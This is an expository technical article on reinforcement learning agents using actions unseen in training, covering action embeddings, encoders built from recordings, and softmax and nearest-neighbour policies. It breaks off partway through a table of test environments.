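# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Use Actions They Never Saw in Training

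## Fixed action sets and the kinds of unseen action

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to a choice of action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of its rewards.

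An agent's action set is the set of actions available to it at a given time. In most reinforcement learning this set is fixed, meaning it is the same in training and in use. If an agent trained with four moves and its builders add a fifth, they normally have to train it again. Several groups of researchers have tried to remove this restriction so that an agent can use an unseen action, one that was not available to it in training. How hard this is depends a great deal on what is new about the action.

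### A robot with four moves

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has a small example in which the agent can be pictured as a robot on a grid. Each cell is a state, and in every cell the robot has four actions: north, south, east and west. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it is and earns a reward of −1. Other moves earn 0, except those out of two special cells. Any move out of the first earns 10 and takes the robot to a cell further down the grid, and any move out of the second earns 5 and also takes it further down.

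Formally, the process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the robot ends up in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

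The agent maximises reward over the long run, and later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the robot moves at random, the cell that gives a reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8, because the robot then lands near an edge and tends to bump into it. The value of a single action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

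The action set may differ from state to state. The same chapter describes a can-collecting robot that can search or wait when its battery is high, and can search, wait or recharge when it is low. Someone still writes down the full list of actions before training starts. Sutton and Barto also count a robot's motors and linkages as part of the environment, so an action is strictly a command, and the movement that follows is the environment's response.

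### Why there is no slot for a fifth move

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the network that set the pattern for much of what followed. It takes in the last four frames of a video game and passes them through several layers, the last of which, before the output, has 256 units. The output layer has one unit per action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game, and each unit gives the estimated Q-value of its own action. If h(s) stands for the 256 numbers that the network computes from the screen, the value of action i is

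Q(s, aᵢ) = wᵢ · h(s) + bᵢ

where wᵢ is a list of 256 weights belonging to that action alone and bᵢ is one more number. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the grid robot has a network like this, and an engineer gives the robot a fifth move, a diagonal step. The network has no w₅ or b₅. The engineer can add them, but they would be untrained, so the score for the diagonal step would be arbitrary, and the robot might take it constantly or never. The weights for the other four moves don't help, even though a diagonal step is a lot like going north and then east, because the network has no input for information about how moves are related.

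The slots' second weakness is that training fixes what each one means. The third output means "east" only because the third command moved the robot east throughout training. If someone swaps two wires, the network produces the same scores, but the robot goes the wrong way. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) describe both problems in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* when they write that such a policy's parameters are "deeply coupled with the number of actions".

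Mnih and colleagues chose to give the network one output slot per action so that it could score every action in a single pass. Earlier networks had taken the action as an input alongside the state and returned one score for the pair, which required a separate pass for every action. For a game with 18 joystick commands that never change, using one slot per action has no drawback. The older layout does not solve the problem of unseen actions by itself either, since a bare label such as "action 5" doesn't describe what the action does, but its action input could hold a description instead.

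### What can be new about an action

The mildest change introduces no unseen actions and only reorders the ones the agent knows, but it is still enough to break a standard policy. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) reordered, replaced and enlarged the action set of Algorithm Distillation, a model that learns from the recorded learning histories of other agents. Reordering alone lowered its success rate in a grid task. Training on shuffled action sets did not improve performance, and they concluded that the architecture itself has to make the order irrelevant.

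A larger set causes a different failure, and *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its agent outputs a point in a continuous space and then searches the discrete actions near that point instead of scoring every action, which should make it more tolerant of changes. Hoppe and colleagues trained it in a maze where actions with neighbouring numbers do similar things, then changed the actuators without retraining. The median reward was 9.58 with the original actuators and 8.28 with two more. With four more it was −4.48, close to the −4.95 that means the agent never reached the goal. In a version of the maze where neighbouring numbers did not mean similar actions, adding just two actuators reduced the reward to −4.95. Shuffling the actuators also reduced it to −4.95 in both mazes. They could not test giving the network more outputs, because the saved network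 would not load. The agent's tolerance for extra actions was therefore narrow here, and it depended on the new actions fitting the pattern of the old ones.

An unseen action can be of a familiar kind or of a kind the agent has never met. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied both in a physics puzzle where the agent places tools to steer a ball towards a goal. In their main experiments, every test tool differed by at least 15 degrees in angle from the most similar training tool. In a harder test they held back whole classes of tools, so that an agent trained with trampolines and cannons, among others, had to use fans and conveyor belts. It still solved a reasonable share of three tasks, though the gap between its training and test performance was wider. The line between the two kinds is blurry, and performance fell gradually as the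 test tools became less similar to the training tools.

Chandak and colleagues point out that if new actions have no relation to the old ones, past experience offers "very little hope". They therefore assume that similar actions have similar effects. Most methods for unseen actions need some version of that assumption to choose well among new actions before trying them.

The last kind of novelty leaves the list of actions unchanged but alters the physical effect of a command. A robot's policy usually issues a target, such as a joint position, 10 to 50 times a second, and a low-level program called the controller turns that target into motor forces at 500 to 1,000 times a second. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) studies what happens when the controller differs from the one the policy trained with. In a simple controller, the force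 is the stiffness setting multiplied by the distance between the target and the joint's current position, so doubling the stiffness doubles that force for the same command. As a result, a stiff arm may jam a plug that a compliant arm would have eased into place.

### Known actions that come and go

Unseen actions differ from actions that are known but not available at every step. For example, an advertising system may have a fixed set of advertisements, some of which it can't show on a given day because their campaigns have run out of budget. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) model this as an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed base set of actions, a random subset of which is available at each step.

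A standard network can already handle part of this by scoring every action and taking the best one available. Boutilier and colleagues use an example to show why that is not quite enough. In the first state, an agent can Stay or Go to a second state, and either action gives a reward of 0.5. From the second state, it can always return by Down, for a reward of 0, and with probability p it can also return by Up, for a reward of 1. An agent that learned its values as if Up were always available will always Go. If p is 0.3, it earns 0.5 on one step and an average of 0.3 on the next, or 0.4 per step, while an agent that always Stays earns 0.5 per step. Going is better only when p is above 0.5.

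The fix is to account for availability when planning. One way is to include the set of available actions in the state, so that "second state, Up and Down available" and "second state, only Down available" become two states. The result is again a standard Markov decision process, but a base set of 20 actions can multiply the number of states by about a million. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this growth is avoidable. The value of an available action does not depend on which others are available, so the best policy is a ranking of the actions in each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked action available.

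Related work studies a simpler version called "sleeping bandits", in which each decision stands alone. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) explains that sequences of decisions are harder because a decision now can affect which actions are likely to be available later. None of this work involves unseen actions. Chandak and colleagues note that in Boutilier's setting an agent may encounter every action it will ever have within one long episode. They also note that including the available set in the state does not work when the set keeps growing, because the states would keep changing too.

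### Where knowledge of a new action comes from

If the training data contain nothing about the fifth move, knowledge about it has to come from one of three other sources. Grouping the methods by source separates them fairly well, both by what they require and by when they fail.

An agent can learn about an unseen action from a description or a recording. Jain and colleagues bounced a test ball off each tool in a separate environment and recorded its path. Such recordings are called action observations, and a second network can compress them into an action embedding, a vector that describes the action. The policy takes this vector as input and can use the tool immediately. This is zero-shot use, meaning the policy needs no retraining and doesn't have to try the action in the task first. It works only if the recording shows the properties that matter for the task.

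Another is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network so that some or all of its weights change. This can be slow. On one of the tool puzzles, Jain and colleagues gave a standard network a fresh output layer and fine-tuned it on the new tools. It needed more than a million steps in the environment to match what their zero-shot policy did without any training on those tools, and a network trained from scratch needed about three million. Some of this training can be avoided. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) keeps the policy in a learned space of action representations and updates only the decoder that turns a representation into a command. Chandak and colleagues split their policy in a similar way.

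The agent can also try the action in the task and see what happens. With in-context adaptation, recent experience in the network's input or memory changes its behaviour without changing its weights. Sinii and colleagues propose a model that works this way. They call their framework zero-shot because it needs no further training, but it is not zero-shot in the stricter sense used here, because the agent has to try its actions. This takes time, and the action set must not change in the meantime. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) reports dropping a plan to use this approach because every action immediately changed which actions were available next, so the model would never have had time to learn what any of them did.

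Some methods combine these sources. Yang and colleagues feed their policy recorded examples of commands and the resulting motions under the new controller, sometimes from a different task, so the policy adapts in context but draws its knowledge from a recording. *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines trial with training. Its agent starts with no list of actions, generates strings of bytes, and learns from rejections which ones the environment will execute. In a grid task, the environment accepted only about 1 percent of roughly 1.75 million attempts across three training runs, yet the agent learned to reach the goal in 50 of 60 test episodes. However, it learned by changing its weights separately for each task, and whether a trained policy would carry over to another environment is an open question.

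These methods cast doubt on a common argument that a narrow agent, one built for a single job, is safe because its action set is fixed. The argument is that a robot with four moves can do only four things, all of which someone has reviewed. But the methods aim to produce agents that can use a fifth move soon after someone connects it, perhaps without any retraining that would prompt a new round of checks. How much of the safety remains depends on whether it came from the missing connection, the agent's inability to use anything new, or people's advance review of the whole list.

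## Describing actions as vectors

One way to let a network score a fifth move is to replace the separate weights it stores for each action with a vector that describes the action. The score becomes

Q(s, a) = e(a) · h(s)

where h(s) is the network's summary of the situation, as before, and e(a) is the action embedding. Actions with similar embeddings then get similar scores, and a new action gets a score as soon as someone supplies its vector. Whether anyone can supply it depends on how the method makes its embeddings. Some methods compute them with a function that accepts any action. Others learn them as entries in a table, and an action outside the table has no entry.

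### Embeddings from text

The simplest description of an action is a sentence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used two text games in which the player reads a passage and picks one of several written options. One network turns the passage into a vector, another turns each option into a vector, and an option's score is the inner product of its vector and the passage's. Each option enters its network as a bag of words, a list of the vocabulary words it contains, without their order. The larger game had an action vocabulary of 419 words.

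Both networks learn from the game's rewards. After each choice, the training procedure compares the predicted score with the reward received plus the discounted best score at the next step, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Every option passes through the same action network, so experience with one option also changes the vectors of others. In a scene where a crowd looks up in terror and flees, the trained network gave "Look up" a score of 16.6 and an option to ignore the alarm and walk on a score of −21.5.

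This network can produce a vector for any new sentence made of words it knows. To test this, He and colleagues had two people paraphrase nearly all the options in the larger game, then ran the trained agent on the new wording. The average final reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5. The network scored "Turn up and look" at 17.5 and "Disregard the caution of others and keep pushing ahead" at −11.9. The better option still scored higher, though the bad one's score was less negative than with the original wording.

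The paraphrase results are limited evidence about unseen actions because the paraphrases led to the same events as the original options. The agent was meeting new names for actions it already knew. About 19 percent of the words in the paraphrases were outside the vocabulary, and the experiment left out some one-word options because their synonyms were unknown words. The tolerance for new wording also did not depend on having two networks. A single network that took the passage and the option together scored the paraphrases slightly closer to the originals than the two-network design did, although it earned far less reward.

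Later versions read the words in order. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes one that uses recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and says that researchers use it in text games because it can handle large and changing lists of actions. Language models use the same approach today when they receive a written description of a new tool. All of these agents depend on a description that is accurate and includes the relevant details.

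### Embeddings from demonstrations

Another source is the way people already use an action. Language researchers had found that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, and Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019), in *The Natural Language of Actions*, applied the idea to actions. Their method, Act2Vec, takes recordings of skilled behaviour and gives one vector to each action and one to each context, where a context is what came just before and after. For an action with vector a and a context with vector c that occurred together, training maximises

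log σ(a · c) + k · E[log σ(−a · c′)]

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, c′ is the vector of a context drawn at random, E is the average over these draws, and k is the number of draws. The left-hand term grows when an action's vector points the same way as the vectors of the contexts it occurred in, and the right-hand term grows when it points away from those of random contexts. Actions that occur in the same contexts therefore get similar vectors.

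The Act2Vec experiments used contexts containing only other actions, because contexts that include states are much harder to train on. Even so, the vectors learned from more than a million replays of the strategy game StarCraft II separated the commands of the game's three species. Within one species, they also separated building from research and from training units.

Two actions are close in this space when people use them in similar circumstances, even if their effects differ. One cluster contains the commands to train Marines, Marauders and Medivacs, because players combine these units. Yet Tennenholtz and Mannor describe Marauders as almost the opposite of Marines. A Medivac is a transport that heals other units, so an agent that had lost its Marines could not simply substitute one.

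A theorem in the same paper justifies treating similar actions as interchangeable when the context is the next state, but it doesn't cover the contexts the experiments used. If the measured association with the next state differs by less than ε between actions, merging them changes the value of a policy by at most 6γε/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount per step. At γ = 0.9, this bound is 54,000ε. Rewards in the paper's setting lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 10, and the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0002.

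Act2Vec can't embed an unseen action because it only learns vectors for actions in its demonstrations. To add a new action, someone would have to demonstrate its skilful use and train Act2Vec again. The vectors do carry over to new tasks. Tennenholtz and Mannor learned vectors for short sequences of moves from 3,000 human moves in a flat maze and used them to help an agent learn a three-dimensional game. But the maze and the game used the same basic commands: forward, turn left and turn right.

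### Embeddings from effects

An agent can also learn what its actions do without a demonstrator. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues took this approach in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a forerunner of their work on changing action sets. They first let the agent act at random, recording each state, the action taken and the next state. They then trained a network to predict the action from the two states.

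The guess has two stages. A function g turns the pair of states into a point e in the embedding space. A matrix W holds one column of numbers for each action, and the closer an action's column is to e, the higher the probability the network assigns to that action. Training minimises

−E[ln P(A | S, S′)]

where S and S′ are the states before and after, A is the action the agent really took, and P is the probability the network gave it. The loss is zero if the network always names the right action with certainty. Actions with similar effects produce similar pairs of states, which g sends to nearby points, so their columns end up close together. The columns are the action embeddings. None of this needs rewards, so the agent can learn them before it has ever reached a goal.

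Chandak and colleagues tried this in a maze where the agent has 12 actuators around it, each pushing it in a different direction. Each actuator is on or off, which gives 4,096 actions. After 2,000 random runs, the learned embeddings were arranged by the net displacement each action produces. Combinations whose pushes nearly cancel lay in the middle, and those that push hard in one direction lay at the edge.

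The policy then picks a point on this map, and the agent takes the action whose column is nearest. Because feedback about one action also informs choices about its neighbours, the method kept learning well as the number of actions grew from 16 to 4,096, while a standard method got steadily worse. In two simulated recommendation tasks built from real users' logs, with 1,498 tutorials and 1,843 software tools as the actions, the method earned up to two and three times as much reward as the standard one. These gains come from handling a large action set well, and every action was available in training.

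A new combination of actuators would have no column in W, so the agent could never select it. The function g could still return a point for the change that the new action causes, since it needs only two states. But the published method uses g only to train the columns. According to Jain and colleagues, neither this method nor Act2Vec can represent unseen actions, because both need a fixed action set.

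### From many recordings to one vector

Jain and colleagues replaced the table with a function that turns a set of recordings of an action into a vector, so it can embed any action that someone can record. They made 1,024 recordings of each action. For a tool, each recording is the path of the test ball. For a block in a tower-building task, it is a picture from one angle. For a navigation skill, which is a fixed sequence of five moves in a grid, it is the path of an agent that starts from a random cell.

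Each recording shows the action mixed with accidents of how it was made, such as the speed of the ball. The function has to extract what the recordings share. Jain and colleagues used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a design that Edwards and Storkey (2016), in *Towards a Neural Statistician*, had introduced for summarising whole datasets. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. This one does so in five steps:

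1. An encoder turns each recording of the action into a vector.
2. It averages these vectors and turns the average into a bell-shaped probability distribution, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate.
3. It draws a vector c from that distribution. This vector stands for the action.
4. Another encoder takes c and one recording, and produces a distribution for a vector z, which stands for what is peculiar to that recording. It draws z from this distribution.
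5. A decoder takes c and z and tries to reproduce the recording. If the recording is a path, the decoder also receives the starting state.

Training adjusts all the networks together to maximise

L = Σ_O ( E_c [ Σ_o ( E_z[log p(o | z, c)] − KL(q(z | o, c) ‖ p(z | c)) ) ] − KL(q(c | O) ‖ p(c)) )

The outer sum runs over the training actions. O is the set of recordings of one action, and o is a single recording in it. q(c | O) is the distribution from step 2, and q(z | o, c) is the distribution from step 4. E_c and E_z are averages over the vectors drawn from these distributions.

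The term log p(o | z, c) is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the real recording, so it is high when the reconstruction is good. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. A network predicts the distribution p(z | c) from c alone, and the divergence from it penalizes anything in z that the action would not lead one to expect. The distribution p(c) is a standard bell curve around zero, the same for every action. The divergence from it penalizes detail in c and keeps the embeddings of all actions in the same region of the space.

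The position of the two penalties makes c describe the action. The penalty on z is inside the sum over recordings, so it counts 1,024 times for each action, while the penalty on c counts once. If a tool always throws the ball to the left, storing that fact in c adds much less penalty than storing it in every z. The speed of one particular ball doesn't help reconstruct the other recordings, so it belongs in z.

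After training, only the encoder from steps 1 and 2 is needed. The embedding is the mean of q(c | O), a list of 16 numbers for a navigation skill and 128 for a tool or a block. To embed an unseen action, someone records it and runs the encoder on the recording, without changing any weights. Edwards and Storkey note that the number of parameters in such a model does not depend on the number of datasets. By contrast, the matrix W needs another column for each new action.

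Averaging 1,024 vectors can preserve useful information if the encoder learns to produce vectors whose average contains it. Suppose a recording were a single number x, and the encoder turned it into the pair x and x². The average of x would be the mean of the data, and the average of x² minus the square of that mean would be the variance. Edwards and Storkey trained their model on 10,000 sets of 200 numbers, with each set drawn from one of four families of distribution. Without labels, the model placed sets from the same family together, and within each family the mean and the variance changed along separate directions.

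For comparison, Jain and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on single recordings and averaged the vectors afterwards. The autoencoder learned only to rebuild each recording with the help of its own vector, so nothing in training made the average meaningful. For instance, if one ball bounces off a tool to the left and another to the right, their vectors might cancel out, and the tool would resemble one that does nothing.

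In two-dimensional plots of unseen tools, the hierarchical embeddings formed clear groups by class, such as cannons or buckets, while the averaged ones were more mixed together. Such plots can mislead because they reduce 128 dimensions to two, but policies that used the averaged embeddings also performed worse, even with the tools they had trained on.

Other comparisons suggest that the encoder works well on unseen actions. Jain and colleagues trained another version on the test actions, but policies that used its embeddings did hardly any better. Videos of the ball worked about as well as lists of its positions. For blocks, the learned embeddings worked better than handwritten descriptions, because a shape's geometry is hard to specify. For navigation skills, which a list of five moves describes completely, the two worked about equally well.

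The encoder needs many training actions. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) lists the need for many datasets as a drawback of the original model, and here each action is one dataset. Jain and colleagues used roughly a thousand training tools and five hundred training skills. A robot with four moves would supply only four datasets, which is very little data for learning how actions differ.

### An encoder for five to nine recordings

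Recordings also take a lot of work to make, because experts often have to script them by hand. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) built AGLO, a system for cases with only five, seven or nine recordings per action. They compare this with 45 in earlier work, though Jain and colleagues themselves report 1,024.

With only five recordings per action, the random quirks of individual recordings no longer average out. AGLO compensates by using the other recordings in the same training batch, which holds 160 recordings of 32 actions. A coarse encoder first turns each recording into a vector separately. AGLO then builds a similarity graph, linking two recordings if the correlation between their vectors is above 0.95, even if they belong to different actions. A graph neural network passes information along the links, so that each vector becomes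 a blend of itself and its neighbours.

Two extra losses shape these refined vectors. The contrastive loss for a recording u is

−log [ exp(r(u, v)/κ) / ( exp(r(u, v)/κ) + Σ_w exp(r(u, w)/κ) ) ]

where r is the correlation between two refined vectors, v is a randomly chosen recording linked to u, and w runs over five randomly chosen recordings that are not linked to it. The constant κ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in correlation count. The loss falls as u becomes more like v and less like the others.

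Because the links come from similarity alone, this loss can pull together recordings of different tools that happened to deflect the ball in the same way, and push apart recordings of the same tool. The classification loss counteracts this. A small network predicts which action each refined vector came from, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct action. To keep this loss low, the vectors must retain the information that distinguishes one tool from another.

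AGLO pools the refined vectors of each action into a distribution for c and trains a hierarchical autoencoder as before. The total loss is

L_total = L_reconstruction + 0.001 · L_classification + 0.1 · L_contrastive

The reconstruction loss has to be the negative of the objective L above, because training now minimises the total. Alchihabi and colleagues omit the minus sign, apparently by mistake.

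The classifier can identify only the training actions, but AGLO can embed a new action without it because the rest of the encoder accepts recordings of any action. Unlike the earlier encoder, this one uses a graph that covers a whole batch, so an action's embedding can depend on which other actions AGLO encodes with it.

The two losses seem to explain only a small part of AGLO's advantage. In one puzzle with five recordings per tool, the full system reached the goal in 23 percent of episodes. Removing the contrastive loss lowered this to 21 percent, and removing the classification loss lowered it to 19 percent. Removing a change that AGLO makes to policy training lowered it to 7 percent. Alchihabi and colleagues do not report results for a version that keeps this change and drops both losses, so the joint effect of the losses is unknown.

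### Two paths and a cell of lava

Suppose the grid robot gets two new actions, each a fixed sequence of three moves: "right, right, up" and "up, right, right". If the robot starts in cell (0, 0), the first action takes it through (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the second takes it through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both end in (2, 1). If (1, 1) contains lava, only the second action destroys the robot.

Both actions move the agent two cells right and one up, so an embedding of net displacement is the same for both. A policy that receives only the embeddings must give the two actions the same score in every state, however long it trains. The method of Chandak and colleagues would have this problem if each sequence counted as one action and the training data came from open ground. The function g would receive only the starting and final cells, so the network could do no better than guess which of the two sequences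 was used. The problem doesn't arise in their own maze, because the actuators all push at once and their pushes have no order. A bag of words also can't distinguish the two sequences, since their descriptions contain the same words.

The encoder of Jain and colleagues can tell the two actions apart because their recordings include every cell on the path in order. Their grid task is much like this example, with a single gap in a wall of lava. But they made the recordings in an empty grid of 80 by 80 cells, so the embeddings contain no information about lava. The policy has to learn about lava in the task itself, where its input includes a map with the lava marked and the episode ends in failure if a skill crosses it. It can then evaluate a skill it has never used by combining the path from the embedding with the lava on the map.

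That works because lava has the same effect on every skill that touches it. Suppose an engineer adds a version of "right, right, up" that leaks fuel. The robot visits the same cells in the empty grid with both versions, so if the recordings show only its position, the encoder gives them the same embedding. The policy will treat the leaking version as safe, even though it leaks fuel next to the lava.

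More recordings in the empty grid would not help, because they would all omit the same information. Someone would have to record the fuel, or record the action near lava, which requires suspecting beforehand that the combination matters. An embedding contains only recorded effects, so a policy that relies on it can't distinguish two actions whose recorded effects are the same.

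## Policies that choose from any list of actions

An embedding describes an action, but the agent also needs a policy that can choose an action from any list of embeddings. Jain and colleagues built such a policy for their tool puzzles and lava grid, and two later systems covered here, AGLO and AGILE, reuse its central part.

### Scoring one action at a time

The policy consists of two networks. One turns the state, such as a picture of the puzzle, into a vector h(s). The other, called the utility function, takes h(s) and the embedding c of a single action, and returns a score for that action in that state. The policy runs the utility function once for every action on the list, with the same weights each time. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

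π(aᵢ | s, A) = exp(f(cᵢ, h(s))) / Σⱼ exp(f(cⱼ, h(s)))

Here A is the list of available actions, f is the utility function, and j runs over the list. The simplest f is the inner product e(a) · h(s). Jain and colleagues used a small separate network, which can learn more complicated rules, for example that a tool's bounciness matters only when the ball is falling fast.

Suppose three actions score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the policy picks them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Now someone adds an unseen action. The same network takes its embedding and gives it a score of 3, whose exponential is 20.09. The sum rises to 31.19, and the probabilities become 64 percent for the new action and 24, 9 and 3 percent for the old ones, without any change to the network's weights. The formula does not adjust for an action being new, so if the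 score of 3 is a mistake, the policy still picks the new action 64 percent of the time.

All three old probabilities shrank by the same factor, so the first action is still 2.7 times as likely as the second. Adding an action always has this effect because each score depends only on the state and the action's own embedding. The policy therefore can't learn that one action is worth taking only when another is on the list.

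The length of the list also affects the probabilities. An action that scores 3 on a list with 49 others that score 0 has a probability of 29 percent. With 499 others, its probability is 4 percent, although the scores have not changed. A policy that learned on short lists will therefore act more randomly on long ones, unless it always takes the action with the highest score. Jain and colleagues sampled actions according to their probabilities, even during testing.

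In some tasks the agent also has to decide where to put the tool. Another network outputs the position from h(s) alone, so its output doesn't take the choice of tool into account. When Jain and colleagues gave this network the chosen tool as an extra input, the success rates barely changed.

Others have used the same form of policy where a description of each action is already available. In *Scaling Up without Fading Out* (2025), a planning program lists the actions that the rules allow in the current state, and each action's embedding records which facts it would make true or false. A network scores each embedding together with the parts of the state the action affects, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Language models also have a fixed action set, the vocabulary from which they pick each word. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs* (2025) adds actions specific to an environment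 and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to take them. The resulting model beat models restricted to their vocabulary by 26.3 percent on Countdown, a number puzzle, but it had to train with the new actions first.

### Picking the nearest action

Scoring every action is slow when there are a million of them. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, noted that a network that takes an action's features as input can assess actions it has never seen, but that its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions. They proposed that the policy output a point in the embedding space, called a proto-action, and that the agent look up the real actions closest to it. With fast approximate search, lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

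Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give two reasons why the nearest action can still be a bad one. A poor action may happen to lie closest to the proto-action even where most nearby actions are good, and two actions that lie close together may have very different values in certain states. The two skills from the lava example, "right, right, up" and "up, right, right", could easily be such a pair.

Distance also gives equal weight to every coordinate of the embedding, even those that don't matter for the task. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, a tool's angle and its friction, and only the angle matters in this puzzle. The policy outputs the point (0.5, 0.5). One available tool is at (0.5, 0.9), with the right angle, and another is at (0.7, 0.5), with the wrong one. The second is nearer, so the agent takes it. The policy can only learn to shift its point until the right tool is closest, and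 that shift may no longer work when the list changes. A utility function could instead learn to ignore friction.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore added a second step. The agent retrieves the k nearest actions, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each and picks the best. They analysed a simple model of how much this helps. Let Q be the value the critic gives the proto-action. Each nearby action is bad with probability p, in which case its value is Q − c, and otherwise its value is a random number between Q − b and Q + b. On average, the best of k such actions falls short of the maximum, Q + b, by

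pᵏ(c − b) + (2b / (k + 1)) · (1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 5, taking the nearest action gives Q − 1 on average. The best of three gives about Q + 0.34, and the best of ten about Q + 0.77, so most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. In this model, neighbours are good or bad independently, so it doesn't cover an embedding that groups bad actions together.

The second step mattered more in some tasks than in others. An agent that always took the nearest action learned to balance a pole with a million possible forces. It also found a near-optimal route through a grid of puddles, where each action was one of 1,048,576 sequences of 20 moves. Many of those sequences are equally good, so a rough choice was enough. In a simulated recommender with 13,138 items, where some states require one particular item, this kind of agent failed to learn. Considering 5 or 10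 percent of the items worked about as well as considering them all. Training with all the items took about 15 times as long as training with 1 percent. None of these experiments included unseen actions.

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of policy on unseen actions, and it did worse than their own policy on both those and the training actions. They used the version that takes the single nearest action. Adding a critic to choose among the k nearest actions would have made it more like their own policy, and if k covers the whole list, the critic scores every action. They also trained a standard network with fixed outputs, then replaced its choice with the most similar new action. This agent did well in training, where its action set was fixed, but poorly on new actions.

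Researchers still use the nearest-action approach when the action set is huge, usually with an added scoring step. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026), which deals with optimisation problems on graphs, lets the user choose between the nearest action and a learned score over the k nearest. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) tested the method of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues on simulated catalogues of 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 items, and the method did worse as the catalogue grew. One weakness, which Hoppe and colleagues point out, is that the policy learns from the critic's estimates at the proto-action, but the critic has trained only on real actions, so its estimates for points between them are unreliable. Their own method samples real actions around the proto-action, has the critic score them, and trains the policy to move towards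 the good ones. It needs as few as 40 samples in a space of 10³⁶ actions.

### Keeping the policy from learning favourites

A policy that can accept any embedding as input may still work well only with the ones it trained on. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because the agent collects its own training data. If it finds early that one cannon solves most puzzles, it will keep using that cannon and learn little about the other actions. Jain and colleagues took three measures against this.

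The first measure gives the agent only a random subset of the training actions in each episode, for example 50 tools out of about a thousand. A cannon it has come to rely on is then usually missing, so it has to solve the puzzle with something else. On every task, the policy trained without this measure did better in training but worse on unseen actions.

The training objective also encourages the agent to vary its actions, by adding β times the entropy of the policy to the reward. The entropy is −Σ π ln π, summed over the actions on the list, and is highest when all actions are equally likely. For probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent it is 0.83, and for three equal probabilities it is 1.10. In the tool puzzles β was 0.005, so with 50 tools the bonus for the choice of tool was at most about 0.02 per step, while the reward for reaching the goal was 10. The bonus usually improved performance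 on both training and unseen actions. In the recommender task, removing it raised performance in training but widened the gap between training and unseen products, because the policy came to rely on certain products.

As a last measure, Jain and colleagues chose among versions of the policy by testing them on actions outside the training set. They randomly divided each environment's actions into about 50 percent for training, 25 percent for validation and 25 percent for the final test. During training they repeatedly tested the policy on the validation actions and kept the version that did best. They also used these actions to set β and the size of the random subsets. Testing on validation actions matters because, in some environments' learning curves, performance on those actions fell while performance on the training actions was still rising.

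Alchihabi and colleagues added another measure in AGLO, their system for actions with only a few recordings. Besides its real embedding, each action gets a synthetic one that mixes it with another action on the list. AGLO represents an action by a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the mixture of actions i and j has

μ_mix = λμᵢ + (1 − λ)μⱼ

σ²_mix = λσᵢ² + (1 − λ)σⱼ² + λ(1 − λ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)²

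where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one coordinate has a mean of 2 for the first tool and 6 for the second, both with a variance of 1, then λ = 0.75 gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The last term makes the mixture wider when the two tools differ more, so the policy meets vectors from the gaps between training tools, where an unseen tool might lie.

The policy scores both vectors of each action and adds their exponentials before it calculates the probabilities. In the earlier example, three actions had scores of 2, 1 and 0. If all three mixtures score 1, the probabilities change from 67, 24 and 9 percent to about 52, 28 and 19 percent, so the agent explores more. AGLO draws λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and near 1 equally, so half of the time the mixture is closer to the other tool. If the policy picks an action because of such a mixture, the agent still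 gets the original tool. Part of the training therefore uses misleading descriptions, and the policy may do better with unseen tools because it learns not to rely on small details of an embedding.

### Four environments

Jain and colleagues tested their policy in four environments.

| Environment | Actions in total | Available per episode | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid World | 1,024 skills of five moves each | 50 | Get past a lava wall to a goal using at most 10 skills |
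| Recommender | 10,000 products | 500 | Make up to 100 recommendations that a simulated user clicks on |
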